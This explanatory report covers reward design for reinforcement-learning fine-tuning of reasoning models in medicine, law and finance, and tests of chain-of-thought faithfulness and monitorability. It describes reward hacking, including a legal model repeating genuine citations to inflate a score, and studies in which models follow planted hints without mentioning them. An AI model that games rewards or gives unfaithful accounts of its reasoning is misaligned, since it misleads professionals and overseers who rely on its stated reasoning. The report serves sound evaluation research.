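# Rule-based rewards for language models in high-stakes domains: format, process and faithfulness

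## The rewards, the training method and what faithful reasoning means

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning improves a language model by having it attempt many questions, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to write from large bodies of text. The method spread quickly after OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing is called the model's chain of thought.

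In medicine, law and finance, the chain of thought matters because a professional may read it and act on it, which rarely happens in competition mathematics. Developers in these fields have therefore begun to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. These rewards change what models write, but they do not necessarily make the written reasoning a true account of how the model reached its answer. Much of the published work does not clearly separate the two effects, partly because papers use the same few words to mean different things.

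### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that takes the question and the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token.

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the policy answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. Each complete response, including both reasoning and answer, is a rollout. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the tokens in better rollouts more likely and those in worse ones less likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy. The main experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step and ran for 10,400 steps. The reward doesn't include a corrected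 response, so in this process the policy learns about reasoning only from which of its own attempts scored well.

"Better" needs a standard of comparison. The method that most of the work on medical reasoning uses is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same question. If a question has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

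$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens likelier, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push. Take eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73. A rare success thus moves the policy a long way, and so does a rare failure. To keep any single update from going too far, the algorithm caps how much a token's changed probability can count, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

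The formula gives each rollout a single advantage, so every step in the rollout, careless or sound, gets the same training signal. When all the rollouts for a question score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *VeriGate* (2026) cites both problems as reasons to score steps separately.

### Outcome, format and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A format reward depends only on layout, such as whether the reasoning and the answer are each enclosed in their own pair of markers. A process reward scores the individual steps of the reasoning.

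*DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for process rewards. It normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Tokens in an early step are therefore also rewarded or penalised for the steps that follow.

These rewards also differ in how they are computed. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed procedure, such as comparing the chosen option with an answer key or checking that the markers are in place, so anyone can work out the score by hand. A learned reward comes from a model trained to give scores, and a process reward model (PRM) is a model of this kind that scores single steps. Outcome and format rewards are usually rule-based. Process rewards usually are not, because simple rules can rarely distinguish a sound clinical inference from an unsound one. One exception is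 *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), which computes its process reward as an F1 score, a standard formula that balances the share of the selected evidence that was right against the share of the right evidence that the system selected.

Rubrics share features of both rule-based and model-based rewards. A rubric is an explicit list of yes-or-no criteria, but a judge, usually another language model, decides whether a step meets them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward design, groups such judges with model-based rewards. That seems right, because the judge's mistakes carry over into the score.

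The distinction between rule-based and model-based rewards matters because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Pan and colleagues rate this risk as low for rule-based rewards and medium for model-based ones, and DeepSeek avoided model-based rewards for reasoning tasks because of it. But a rule protects only what it checks, and comparing an answer with an answer key does not check the reasoning.

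### One correct diagnosis, three faulty chains of thought

An invented case shows how much can go wrong in the reasoning behind a correct answer. A 58-year-old woman comes to hospital with sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain, eight days after a knee replacement. Her pulse is 112, her blood oxygen is low at 90 percent, her left calf is swollen and her chest X-ray is clear. The right answer is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. A good chain of thought would be roughly as follows. Recent surgery makes clots more likely, and the swollen calf suggests one in a leg vein. If a piece of that clot travelled to the lung, it would explain the breathlessness, the fast pulse and the low oxygen. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia less likely.

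Suppose instead that the model writes that the clear X-ray *proves* there is a clot. The model cites real evidence, since the X-ray result is in the record, but draws a bad inference from it. Healthy people also have clear X-rays, and doctors confirm an embolism with a different scan. This chain of thought therefore lacks validity, which requires each step to be true and to follow from what came before.

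Groundedness means that the case record or the retrieved evidence supports each step. Suppose the model writes that the patient had a clot in her leg some years ago, which raises the odds of another. The medical principle is correct, but the record contains no such history, and the model made it up. If she happened to have had a clot that nobody wrote down, the step would be true and the inference sound, but the step would still be ungrounded. More often, an invented finding is false as well as ungrounded.

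Finally, suppose the prompt ends with a line from the referring doctor, who thinks this is a pulmonary embolism. The model writes the good chain of thought above, word for word, and every step is true and based on the record. But without the doctor's line, the same model answers pneumonia. The doctor's opinion determined the answer, yet the chain of thought never mentions it. Giving weight to a colleague's view may be reasonable, but omitting it makes the chain of thought unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually led the model to its answer.

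| Fault in the chain of thought | Correct answer | Valid | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray "proves" a clot | Yes | No | Yes, for the findings it cites | Unknown from the text |
| Invented history of a clot | Yes | Yes, if the history happens to be true | No | Unknown from the text |
| Unmentioned hint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An outcome reward gives all of these responses full marks, and so does a format reward if the markers are in place. A judge who knows medicine could catch the claim about the X-ray, and a judge who compares the text with the record could catch the invented history. Neither would find anything to mark down in the hinted response, because the same words would be a faithful account from a model that really did rely on the surgery and the calf. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and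 colleagues, 2026) describes faithfulness as a relation between the trace and the computation rather than a property of the trace alone. A process reward computed only from the text can therefore act directly on validity and groundedness, but at best indirectly on faithfulness.

A model can use both the prompt and its chain of thought when it produces an answer, so a hint in the prompt can affect the answer without passing through the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats unfaithful reasoning as this kind of shortcut.

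Real models behave much like the invented one. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions with an explicit hint added. When the hint named the correct option, the models chose it 99 to 100 percent of the time. They had answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly without a hint, so this result alone is weak evidence that the hint swayed them. The wrong hints provide stronger evidence. The models followed them 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the wrong-hint cases but followed the wrong hints about as often as the others.

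Evidence that models can reach correct answers through invalid steps comes mostly from mathematics. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which as many as 51.8 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning.

### Monitorability

The remaining property, monitorability, is how well a person or another model can predict the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. In the hint case, the model did not say that the referring doctor's suspicion of an embolism had tipped the balance, so no reader could have guessed from its chain of thought that the answer might change without the doctor's line.

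Monitorability comes from AI safety research, where the aim is to catch a model that is about to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that a chain of thought can be useful for this purpose without representing all of the model's reasoning. Monitorability is therefore less demanding than faithfulness in that respect, but it also requires that the reader be able to use what the chain of thought contains.

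Work by Li and colleagues suggests that a model's stated reasoning can affect its answer even when other models can't grade that reasoning reliably. In their study of models that looked for security flaws in code, interventions on a model's internal activations gave some statistically borderline evidence that a stated reasoning step affected the verdict. But a jury of three language models graded that model's analyses correctly only 42 percent of the time, even though it had the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. Always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53 percent. In a companion study, a monitor identified the answers that an authority's hint had changed, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, and the study did not verify whether the reasoning was faithful.

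Training can also change faithfulness and monitorability by different amounts. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained models to reason more briefly and found that faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, while monitorability mostly did not. Their cues for the medical questions were similar to the referring doctor's line, for example a sentence reporting that most of the user's colleagues favour a certain answer. Because nobody can observe the model's computation directly, they measure faithfulness by whether the chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They use "monitorability" only for detecting a particular influence. However, both involve predicting behaviour from text, so both would count as monitorability on the broad definition above.

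### Two meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" causes even more confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the literature uses it in two senses. The more common one is consistency with the question, the evidence and the earlier steps, which is the same as groundedness and validity. The other is accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard definition of this second sense and distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility.

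Medical papers on reward design mostly use "faithful" in the more common sense. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, are explicit that they mean faithfulness to retrieved evidence, so an explanation is faithful when that evidence entails every claim in it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, call steps faithful when they use evidence as a clinician-designed rubric prescribes. Both are worthwhile targets, but the hinted response in the invented case could pass either check. A review of scoring instruments, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), calls faithfulness in the stricter sense the clearest gap in the field and warns that good clinical documentation does not establish it. From here on, this report uses "faithful" only in the stricter sense and describes results on evidence support as results on groundedness, even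 when the original title uses "faithful".

The difference matters little when someone can check the answer. A clinician, a lawyer or a loan officer often cannot check it before acting, and uses the reasoning to decide how far to trust the answer and what to do next. Chen and colleagues describe a system that recommends the right heart drug but credits it with a 38 percent reduction in events, when the trial showed 14 percent. A doctor who believes the figure may monitor the patient less closely. This is a failure of groundedness, which someone could find by reading the trial report, just as a lawyer can look up a cited case.

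Readers may not be able to tell when a model's reasoning is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction. They suggest this may be the worst case of all. Similarly, if a loan officer tells an applicant that the model refused the loan because of high debt, but the refusal was actually based on something else in the file, the applicant can pay off the debt and be refused again for the same reason.

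## Writing the outcome and format rewards

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero recipe

Most later recipes start from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone before it built R1. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For a maths problem, a rule compares the reference answer with the model's final answer, which has to be in a specified place, such as a box. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. The model receives the format reward for enclosing its reasoning in the markers. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning, because DeepSeek wanted to observe how the reasoning developed without steering it.

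DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because of reward hacking and because retraining one would require more computation and complicate the training process. It used learned reward models for general requests, where no rule can check how helpful a response is. It included them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

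With this simple recipe, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance, a tradeoff DeepSeek accepted.

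### Checking the answer

In medicine, law and finance, answers come in several forms, and each needs its own check. Multiple choice is the simplest. *DianJin-R1* (2025) describes a financial model whose accuracy reward is 1 if the text between the answer markers exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. With four options, however, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

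A clinical calculation needs a tolerance, since two correct calculations can differ in rounding. Creatinine clearance, for example, is a measure of kidney function that doctors use to set drug doses. For a 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the standard Cockcroft-Gault formula gives 67.8 mL/min. A model that omits the formula's correction for women gets 79.7, which is 18 percent too high. A 5 percent tolerance rejects that answer and a 20 percent tolerance accepts it, so the developer has to know the likely mistakes before choosing the tolerance. Scores that add up points for clinical findings should have no tolerance, because a wrong total usually means the model missed a finding or made one up.

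Hospitals also record diagnoses as codes, which a program can compare exactly. In the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, I26.99 is a pulmonary embolism without acute strain on the right side of the heart, I26.09 is one with it, and J18.9 is pneumonia. If the reference is I26.99, exact matching gives both other codes zero, even though I26.09 is also a pulmonary embolism. Giving partial credit for matching the first three characters would separate them, but it would also reward the model for getting the severity wrong.

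Free-text diagnoses are harder to score, because "PE", "lung clot" and "acute pulmonary thromboembolism" can all be the same answer. The usual solution is to ask another model whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. *Fin-R1* (2025) does this in finance, with Qwen2.5-Max as the judge. It uses the same markers and two rewards as DeepSeek, but the judge's errors now affect the outcome reward. A policy might learn to write "embolism or pneumonia" if the judge accepts hedged answers. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) gives the judge a larger role by adding a "legal validity" reward to the accuracy and format rewards. The judge assesses whether the legal model's output fits the intended legal solution, applies principles such as the syllogism and follows citation standards.

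Some legal answers allow a rule instead. A Chinese criminal judgment names the statutory articles, the charge and the sentence, and Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, score each of these separately. For the articles, they multiply the share of the model's articles that are right by the share of the right articles that the model found:

$$R_{\text{article}} = \frac{k}{m} \times \frac{k}{n}$$

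Here m is the number of articles the model cites, n is the number in the actual judgment and k is the number that appear in both. If the judgment cites two articles and the model cites only one of those, it earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the model cites ten articles, including both of the right ones, it earns 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so citing every article that might apply lowers the reward. The same formula scores the charges.

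Sentences vary too much for an exact match, so Kang and colleagues reward closeness:

$$R_{\text{sentence}} = \exp\left(-\xi \, \frac{|\hat{S} - S|}{S}\right)$$

where S is the true sentence, Ŝ the predicted one and ξ sets how fast the reward falls. With ξ = 3, the value they use for evaluation, and a true sentence of 36 months, a prediction of 30 months earns 0.61 and one of 18 months earns 0.22. The reference in all of these checks is what the court decided. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, court records may contain historical biases, and a model that earns full marks will have learned to reproduce them.

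*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter legal check. The model would translate statutes into formal code, and a proof checker (a program that accepts only logically valid derivations) would assign one of three reward levels. Because logically valid code can still misstate the law, the proposal adds tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples.

Many financial answers are single figures. *FinWorld* (2025) follows DeepSeek and compares a boxed answer with the reference. Such a comparison must first put both figures in the same units, because 4.2 percent, 0.042 and 420 basis points are the same value. *Alpha-R1* (2025) has no answer key. Its model selects trading signals, and the reward is the return the resulting portfolio made. The paper calls financial rewards "verifiable yet noisy". Anyone can confirm the return, but it doesn't reliably show whether the choice was sound, because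 a sound choice can lose money in a bad month and a careless one can make money.

### Adding the rewards or requiring both

A developer who scores a response's answer and layout separately has to combine the two scores. The table shows three ways of scoring four rollouts for the same question, one rollout for each combination of right or wrong answer and tidy or untidy layout. In this example, the checker can find the answer even in an untidy response. The GRPO advantage is in brackets.

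| Rollout | Rewards added | Paid only if right and tidy | −1 if untidy, otherwise 1 or 0 for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, tidy | 2 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+1.51) |
| Right, untidy | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | −1 (−0.90) |
| Wrong, tidy | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (+0.30) |
| Wrong, untidy | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) | −1 (−0.90) |

Adding the outcome and format rewards, as DeepSeek did, does not penalize a wrong but tidy answer. A gated reward, which is given only when the answer is right and the layout is tidy, makes both wrong answers less likely, but also makes the right answer in an untidy layout less likely. The last column follows a penalty that *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested, which makes a wrong answer more likely and a right one less likely purely because of their layout.

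Adding the two rewards also causes a problem on hard questions. Suppose all four answers are wrong and one is also untidy. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.58 for each tidy response and −1.73 for the untidy one, so the update reinforces three wrong answers and the reasoning behind them. Under the gated reward, all four score 0 and the update reinforces none of them.

Giving the format reward a smaller weight helps with the mixed group in the table, but not with the group of wrong answers. With a weight of 0.1, the mixed group's scores become 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages become +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, so both wrong answers are discouraged. In the group of wrong answers, the scores become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues,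 2025) surveys several variants of GRPO, including one called Dr. GRPO that leaves out this division. With Dr. GRPO, a small format weight has only a small effect on the advantages.

Some developers instead give layout a large reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 3 points for correctly paired markers. It adds 0.5 points for each of the four markers that appears exactly once and subtracts 1 point for each that doesn't. A perfect layout therefore scores 5 points and a response with no markers scores −4, whatever the answer. Scoring markers individually rewards partial progress in learning the layout, but while the layout still varies between rollouts, differences this large can outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

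*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, gives a practical reason for gating. When the format rule required only the reasoning markers, the model kept adding garbled text after its answer, and responses grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The developers prevented this by giving credit only to responses that closed both pairs of markers and then stopped.

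Gating leaves more groups with identical scores, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards in such groups. DAPO, another GRPO variant in the survey, keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong rollout. It does this partly for stability, because the rest of the training objective, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model, can still affect the update when a group's advantages are all zero. The developers of a model called MiMo found that discarding mastered questions could itself make training unstable, so they kept those questions in a separate pool and drew on it 10 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues describe a third approach, which adds a little random noise to each reward so that no two are exactly equal. Its inventors report steadier training, but in a group of four wrong answers, which ones the update favours depends only on the noise.

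### Unequal errors and declining to answer

A reward of 1 or 0 treats all errors alike, but in medicine, sending home a patient with an embolism is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Even the graded sentencing reward in *JPO* gives a sentence that is six months too long the same reward as one that is six months too short.

Under standard GRPO, subtracting more for the worse error has no effect when there are only two possible answers. Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1, calling an embolism pneumonia scores −3, and calling pneumonia an embolism scores −1. Each question has one true diagnosis, so the rollouts for an embolism case score either 1 or −3, and the rollouts for a pneumonia case score either 1 or −1. When a group contains only two different scores, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages however far apart those scores are.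 The developer has to make the worse error count more in another way, for example by giving embolism cases more weight in the update or by leaving out the division.

Penalties start to matter when the model has a third option, such as declining to answer and referring the case to a doctor. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is better than abstaining only if

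$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With c = 0, the model should always guess. With c = 3, it should answer only when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right, and with c = 9, only above 90 percent. The value of c changes the advantages too. Suppose one rollout is right, one abstains and two are wrong. With c = 0, the abstention has the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.58. With c = 3, the scores are 1, 0, −3 and −3, and the abstention's advantage becomes +0.70, against −0.98 for each wrong answer.

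A large penalty for wrong answers may teach the policy to abstain on everything early in training, when most of its answers are wrong. All the rollouts then score 0, so the policy gets no signal that it could have answered some of the questions.

### Whether a format reward is needed

Models learn a layout quickly. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open replication of R1-Zero, reports that the share of responses in the prescribed layout rose rapidly without a format reward. Only correct answers were rewarded, and a program read these from between the answer markers. The survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that the format reward in Open-Reasoner-Zero reached its maximum within about 60 steps, but this figure presumably refers to the rise in the share of responses in the prescribed layout.

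The corrected account is a stronger argument against a separate format reward. If a program checks only one place for the answer, a right answer anywhere else earns no reward, so the outcome reward already trains the model to follow that part of the layout. The prompt also helped by describing the layout and ending with the marker that opens the reasoning.

The survey, published in May 2025, also found no rigorous ablation of the format reward, which would compare training runs that differ only in whether they use it. *SimpleRL-Zoo*, published two months earlier, comes close. Zeng and colleagues trained models on mathematics with and without a penalty of −1 for breaking the prescribed layout. Llama-3.1-8B was poor at following the layout. With the penalty, it soon wrote much longer responses that were no more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the layout from the start,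 but with the penalty its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became shorter. This is good evidence against a harsh penalty, but it doesn't show that a mild bonus does harm.

There is less evidence on milder rules. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) reports no significant difference in performance with or without format rewards. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), also on mathematics, simple format bonuses added to the score often worked best, while a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer could make training collapse early. Both that rule and the successful one in *Ring-Zero* were meant to stop the model from rambling after its answer. Zeng and colleagues' explanation that strict rules hurt models that can't yet follow them would account for both results if the much larger Ring-Zero model could satisfy its rule more easily.

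Two legal studies from 2026 are closer to the intended use. In *JPO*, a "structure" reward gives credit for including four sections (facts, statutes, charge and sentence) and making each long enough. When Kang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model without this reward, the score for including all four sections fell from 0.967 to 0.861. Accuracy on the statutory articles fell only from 0.929 to 0.916, and the sentencing score from 0.536 to 0.512. The reward mainly improved the layout, though it also appeared to improve the answers slightly.

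*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for the legal task with six auxiliary rewards, three of which checked markers, machine-readable structure and citation format. The average score was 0.7684 with the task reward alone and 0.7671 with all six added at once. Using them one at a time, and dropping each when it stopped helping, raised the score to 0.7718. Also returning to the best saved version of the model at each change raised it to 0.7786. The experiment doesn't isolate the format rewards, but it fits the evidence that format rewards saturate early. A developer who uses one can probably switch it off once the model has learned the layout.

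### What a format reward cannot show about content

Typical code for a format reward examines very little. *SATQuest* (2025) includes two functions adapted from Open-R1, a widely used open-source library. One gives 0.25 for each of four markers that appears exactly once, in any order. The other looks for a reasoning section followed by an answer section and bases its score on the share of the response they make up. Both would give full marks to a response with both sections empty. The length requirement in *JPO* rules out empty sections, but a long enough section earns full marks regardless of its content.

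*LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a rule-based "process reward" that encourages a legal model to write intermediate steps before its final output. The developers chose rules because labelled data were scarce and because errors in a learned reward model could have serious consequences in law. But the name can be misleading, because rewarding a model for writing steps is different from rewarding it for writing good ones. Hu, Xiao and colleagues similarly criticise LexPro's rewards for mainly targeting format and structure rather than legal correctness.

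Rules can check some content, but a policy can exploit those rules too. Hu, Xiao and colleagues used six auxiliary rewards, one of which is the share of statute citations in the reasoning that appear in a database of real statutes. When they kept this reward on throughout training, it rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. Citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46 because the model had learned to repeat genuine ones. A response with two genuine citations and one invented one scores 0.67. Adding nine repeats of the genuine citations raises the score to 11/12, or 0.92, even though the response still contains an invented statute that a lawyer might rely on. Counting each statute once would close this loophole, but the model could still pad its reasoning with real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

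DeepSeek said it used a format reward because a clearly marked reasoning section is easier to interpret and analyse. The markers show a reader where to look, but the reward counts any text between them as reasoning. We need a separate experiment to find out whether the answer depends on the content of that text or only on its presence.

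## Testing whether visible reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer

Researchers cannot tell from a chain of thought alone whether it is faithful, so they change either the question or the chain of thought and see how the model responds. They might add a hint to the question, alter a patient's age, or cut the chain of thought short. Both approaches date from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts sway models whose explanations never mention the bias, and Lanham and colleagues truncated reasoning or added mistakes to it to see whether the answer changed.

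### Adding a hint

A hint test starts with a question the model has already answered. The researcher asks the question again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue has presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions this influence. The score is the share of switched answers for which it does.

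The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of cue, including an expert's opinion and a leaked answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25 percent of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

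Young gave the same six kinds of cue to 12 open-weight models. The five text cues changed the answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found that the model acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model itself may have changed since the first test. A percentage from a hint test therefore means little without the wording of the cue and the instructions to the judge.

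Young also scored the same responses with a program that searched each chain of thought for telltale words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models judged the responses without a match. The overall acknowledgement rate rose to 82.6 percent, and some models changed rank.

| Model | Acknowledged, by keyword search and three judges | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
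|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first among the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The gap is widest for the expert's opinion, the cue most like the referring doctor's line in the embolism case, where the rates are 97.3 and 53.9 percent. The methods probably differ because a keyword search counts any mention of the cue, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then answers B has mentioned the cue without stating that it affected the answer.

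In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young describes this as suppression, although a final answer may omit the cue because it is short. Either way, a clinician who sees only that answer would not learn about the cue.

A hint test covers only the planted cue, so a model's explanation can mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else. The test also requires a cue that influences the model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues tried a subtler cue by giving the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B. On questions where B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2 percent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but it had so little effect that there was nothing to report.

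### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the chain of thought

In a truncation test, the researcher cuts off the chain of thought after, say, a quarter of its steps and has the model answer from what is left. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the other three quarters to reach it. In an error test, the researcher changes a step, for instance from "the left calf is swollen" to "the left calf is normal", and lets the model continue. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in this test, because the model may have ignored the step, or it may have compared the step with the case record and corrected the mistake, as a doctor would want.

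The inserted error must not give away the wrong answer, because the model being tested could then copy that answer without following the reasoning. To prevent this, *RFEval* (2026) instructs the model that writes the flawed reasoning not to use option letters or phrases such as "therefore", and to stop before reaching a conclusion.

Any edit might change a model's answer, so researchers also insert a harmless sentence as a control. If the answer changes as often after the harmless sentence as after the error, the content of the error wasn't the cause. Another test replaces the whole chain of thought with neutral filler of the same length, such as a row of dots. If the model does equally well with the dots, the content of its reasoning contributed nothing, though the extra computation may have helped. This test would show whether a format reward has produced useful reasoning or only text between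 markers.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest set of such tests on medical questions. They edited the chains of thought of 14 models by cutting them in half, deleting, altering or reordering steps, and inserting neutral sentences. The median effect on accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the models it was no more than 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Writing out the reasoning had hardly helped anyway, since the median accuracy across nine open-weight models was 0.4 points lower with a chain of thought than without one.

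These results suggest that the models didn't need their written reasoning to answer multiple-choice medical questions. They are weaker evidence about how the models reached particular answers. The models could still see the question, so a model with a damaged chain of thought could solve it again. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Xu and colleagues also report an "early commitment" rate of 93 percent for the two open-weight models trained specifically for reasoning. But they count a response as committed if its answer stays the same after at least one of three cuts to the chain of thought, and the mildest cut leaves three quarters of it in place.

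In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the models' visible reasoning. On 486 medical exam questions, this changed the answer less than 2 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 48 percent for the reasoning mode of Grok-4. On five other tasks, o4-mini's answer changed between 74 and 88 percent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B answered 62 percent of the medical questions with a single token, so those answers had no reasoning to remove.

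Reasoning can be useful even when the figure is low. In the same study, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 percent of a set of maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96 percent when it could reason first. Yet removing a single step changed only about 1 percent of its answers. The model needed the chain of thought as a whole, but the steps overlapped so much that it could do without any one of them. In the embolism case, deleting the sentence about surgery would still leave the swollen calf and the low oxygen.

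*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* raises the same objection to a test by Afolabi and colleagues, in which only about 10 percent of steps changed the answer when removed. Each step had to quote a passage from the question, and Afolabi and colleagues removed a step by blanking out the passage it quoted in the question, rather than deleting the step from the chain of thought, so the result shows how often the model needed a particular piece of evidence. They also found that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong, and took this as a sign of unfaithfulness. But the rate of corrections was calculated from the 8 to 14 questions that each model had got wrong.

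### Measuring how much the reasoning moves the answer

A truncation test usually records only whether the final answer changed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use probabilities instead. They cut the chain of thought after each of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached. If pₖ is this probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after the full chain, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

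$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or some other answer, so the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

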